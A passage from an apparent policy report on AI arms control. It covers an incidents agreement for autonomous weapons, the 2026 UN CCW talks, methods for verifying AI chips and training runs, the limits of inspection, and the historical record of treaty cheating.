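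Horowitz also proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other, sometimes until they collided. The two navies agreed to keep their distance, not to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at each other's ships, and to warn of dangerous exercises. Officers from both sides met every year to review what had gone wrong. Horowitz credits the agreement with mildly reducing the risk of accidental conflict. It did not stop deliberate acts, such as when two Soviet ships bumped American warships in the Black Sea in 1988.

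An agreement on autonomous systems would have governments share information about the systems they deploy. This matters because it is hard to convince anyone that a software failure was an accident. A drone's owner may not know why it fired, whereas a captain who rams another ship can at least explain what happened.

Suppose a navy's uncrewed boats treat anything that comes within 500 metres as a threat. If the navy told its rival, a cautious captain would stay a kilometre away, but a hostile one would learn how to provoke the boats or how close an attacker could get without setting them off. Horowitz has the same worry about disclosure in general, and adds that details about safety might help a rival make its own weapons more reliable. He would start by sharing techniques that improve safety without improving performance, as coded locks do for nuclear weapons, but admits that nobody yet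 knows what the AI equivalent would be.

An outsider can see a boat's guns but not how much of its behaviour is automatic, so neither side could verify the other's reports. Horowitz therefore expects the agreement to work best in peacetime, when both sides want to avoid a fight and have little to gain from lying about a particular boat.

### The UN decision on autonomous weapons

The broadest talks on such rules take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. In October 2026 the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed that members negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons and finish a draft by 2028. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the plan called for 15 days of negotiation a year for two years.

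At the conference in Geneva that November, a clear majority supported a binding treaty, but its opponents weakened the text a few words at a time. By Løvold's account in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), the treaty was being described as "an instrument" by two o'clock on the last morning. Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions had been removed.

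Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and that members will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Switzerland, which presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that members had not agreed to start negotiating binding rules immediately.

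Løvold is a committed critic of the process, but the wording supports him because any member can still block a binding text in 2028. A planner should assume that no new treaty from this forum will restrict autonomous weapons before 2029. If the relevant software doubled in capability every six months, it would be 16 times as capable by the time the experts finished. The majority could instead write a treaty elsewhere, as supporters of a landmine ban did in 1997, though the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty.

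### Verification

A planner learns more from a promise if someone can check it. Analysts can estimate a rival's computing power from satellite images and trade records, but an agreement would let them compare that estimate with the rival's own figures and inspectors' findings. It would also make a hidden capability more likely to be detected, so planners could be more reassured when they find no sign of one.

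The simplest approach is to count chips and data centres. Only a few factories make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record each chip when it leaves the factory and later check that it is where its owner says it is. Small errors still matter, because a 2 percent error in a count of a million chips leaves 20,000 unaccounted for. If those 20,000 were like the chips in the earlier data-centre example, they would need about 320 days to do what 71,000 could do in 90, so a patient government could train a large model using only the uncounted chips.

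Engineers could also build chips with a feature that helps to locate them. A server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometres away. A slower reply doesn't prove the chip is farther away, because networks also cause delays.

Inspectors can't learn what chips are doing by counting them. They would need chips that sign a record of their work with a secret key that the owner can't copy. Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme of this kind in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was training. Developers would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors would check that the fingerprints on a sample of chips matched those records.

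Inspectors can check a fairly small sample. If a country declares 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for a banned project, inspectors who examine 300 chips at random have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of those. If the project uses only 100 chips, the chance drops to 26 percent, although the project would take ten times as long. Inspectors who sample only declared chips have no chance of finding any that are kept in an undeclared building.

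| Method | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and data centres | A build-up large enough to train a leading model | Better algorithms, stolen models, smuggled chips |
| Hardware that attests to its use | A banned training run on declared chips | Work on older or undeclared chips, and harmful uses of a permitted model |
| On-site inspection | Undeclared equipment, or dangerous abilities in a model that inspectors may test | Sites that nobody knows about, and models stored elsewhere |

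Better algorithms are the most serious gap. Suppose two countries agree to limit the computing that goes into any one model, and programmers halve the computing needed for a given result every year. After three years, the same limit would allow a model that would have needed eight times as much computing when the agreement began. Negotiators could lower the limit each year, but they would have to base the cuts on published research. If one country found a better method and kept it secret, its rival would see full compliance and still fall behind.

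None of these methods would reveal much about cyber weapons either, because a model that finds software flaws for companies to fix uses the same chips and much the same program as one that finds flaws to exploit.

### When inspection exposes too much

More intrusive inspection would close some of these gaps, but the host may not be able to accept it. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), argue that this is the main reason governments seldom limit their arms. Inspectors have to see enough to be sure that the host is complying. What they see may also help their own government attack it. An agreement is possible only if

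*least access the inspecting side needs ≤ most access the host can safely give*

Suppose a country has 100 military sites, any one of which could contain a banned project. Its rival will sign an arms agreement only if inspectors have at least a 70 percent chance of finding the project, so they must visit 70 sites. The country believes it could survive a surprise attack only if the rival knew the layout of at most 50 sites. Both might prefer an agreement to an arms race, but no number of visits is acceptable to both. If a new sensor let inspectors check 70 sites for the project while learning the layout of only 40, the two countries could sign.

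Iraq in the 1990s, one of Coe and Vaynman's cases, shows that a state can reasonably fear weapons inspections. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors partly to protect himself. American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications, and in December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed the country.

Arms control negotiators have found ways for each side to check the number of the other's weapons without learning much that would help it destroy or copy them. During the Cold War, they counted missile submarines without asking where they were on patrol. Under the later New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design.

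The security risk of inspecting AI depends on what the inspection reveals. Satellites can already photograph large data centres, so confirming their locations gives an attacker little help. The models and training methods inside are much more sensitive. Hendrycks and colleagues have suggested that an AI system could inspect a developer's files inside a sealed room and report only whether the developer had broken the rules. Engineers from both sides would then erase the system. Cryptographers are working towards a similar result with methods for proving that a statement about data is true without disclosing the data.

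Both sides would have to trust the inspection equipment. The host would worry that it sent out more than a yes or no, and the inspectors would worry that the host had rigged it to always report yes. One remedy is to build several identical machines, pick one at random to use, and let each side take some of the others apart. That works better for a simple radiation detector than for a large AI model, because the model's builders may not be able to find a hidden instruction in it. For AI, such checks are still proposals, and chips already in use were not designed for them.

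### The case against relying on agreements

Sceptics can point to worse failures than slow negotiations. The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, and in 1972 it and the Soviet Union signed a convention that banned such weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. Russia admitted to it in 1992, after about 20 years in which the ban had restrained only the American side.

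The Soviet Union also broke its 1972 treaty on missile defences by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. American satellites detected it in 1983. Soviet leaders denied the violation for six years before admitting it and taking the radar down, but American planners could take the radar into account in the meantime. Most of the AI capabilities that planners worry about are harder to detect than the radar, as the biological programme was.

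Stakes matter as well as visibility. Let *d* be the chance of detecting a cheat, *G* the gain from cheating undetected and *P* the penalty after detection. Cheating pays if

*(1 − d) × G > d × P*

If the gain from cheating is 50 and the penalty for being caught is 100, a one-in-three chance of detection is enough to deter it. If cheating could bring a decisive advantage worth 1,000, the same penalty would deter it only if the chance of detection were at least 91 percent. Agreements are therefore least dependable when the stakes are highest, and demonstrations of restraint are hard to believe for the same reason.

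Agreements also face political resistance. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science policy, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), the Cornell political scientist Sarah Kreps says that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also prize AI as a means of competing, which makes bold joint action very difficult. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a gradual approach to agreements when he addressed the UN Security Council. Roytburg reports that he would begin with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to verify commitments, and later add a global alert system.

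The sceptics' argument is strong against agreements that leave a country exposed if its rival cheats. One example is a pledge to make every drone wait for an officer's approval, since a rival could switch to automatic fire on the first day of a war and nobody could detect this in advance. The argument is much weaker against measures that a country would want anyway. A government with secure nuclear forces is safer if a person controls its launches, whatever its rival does. A hotline costs little, and a listener who expects lies is not much worse off hearing one than hearing nothing.

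A planner can use such an agreement without depending on it by treating the adversary's cooperation as a critical assumption and choosing a signpost that would show if that cooperation stopped. Test messages on the Washington-Moscow hotline were a good signpost. Operators at each end sent them around the clock, often using passages from literature, so either side would have known within hours if the other had stopped answering.
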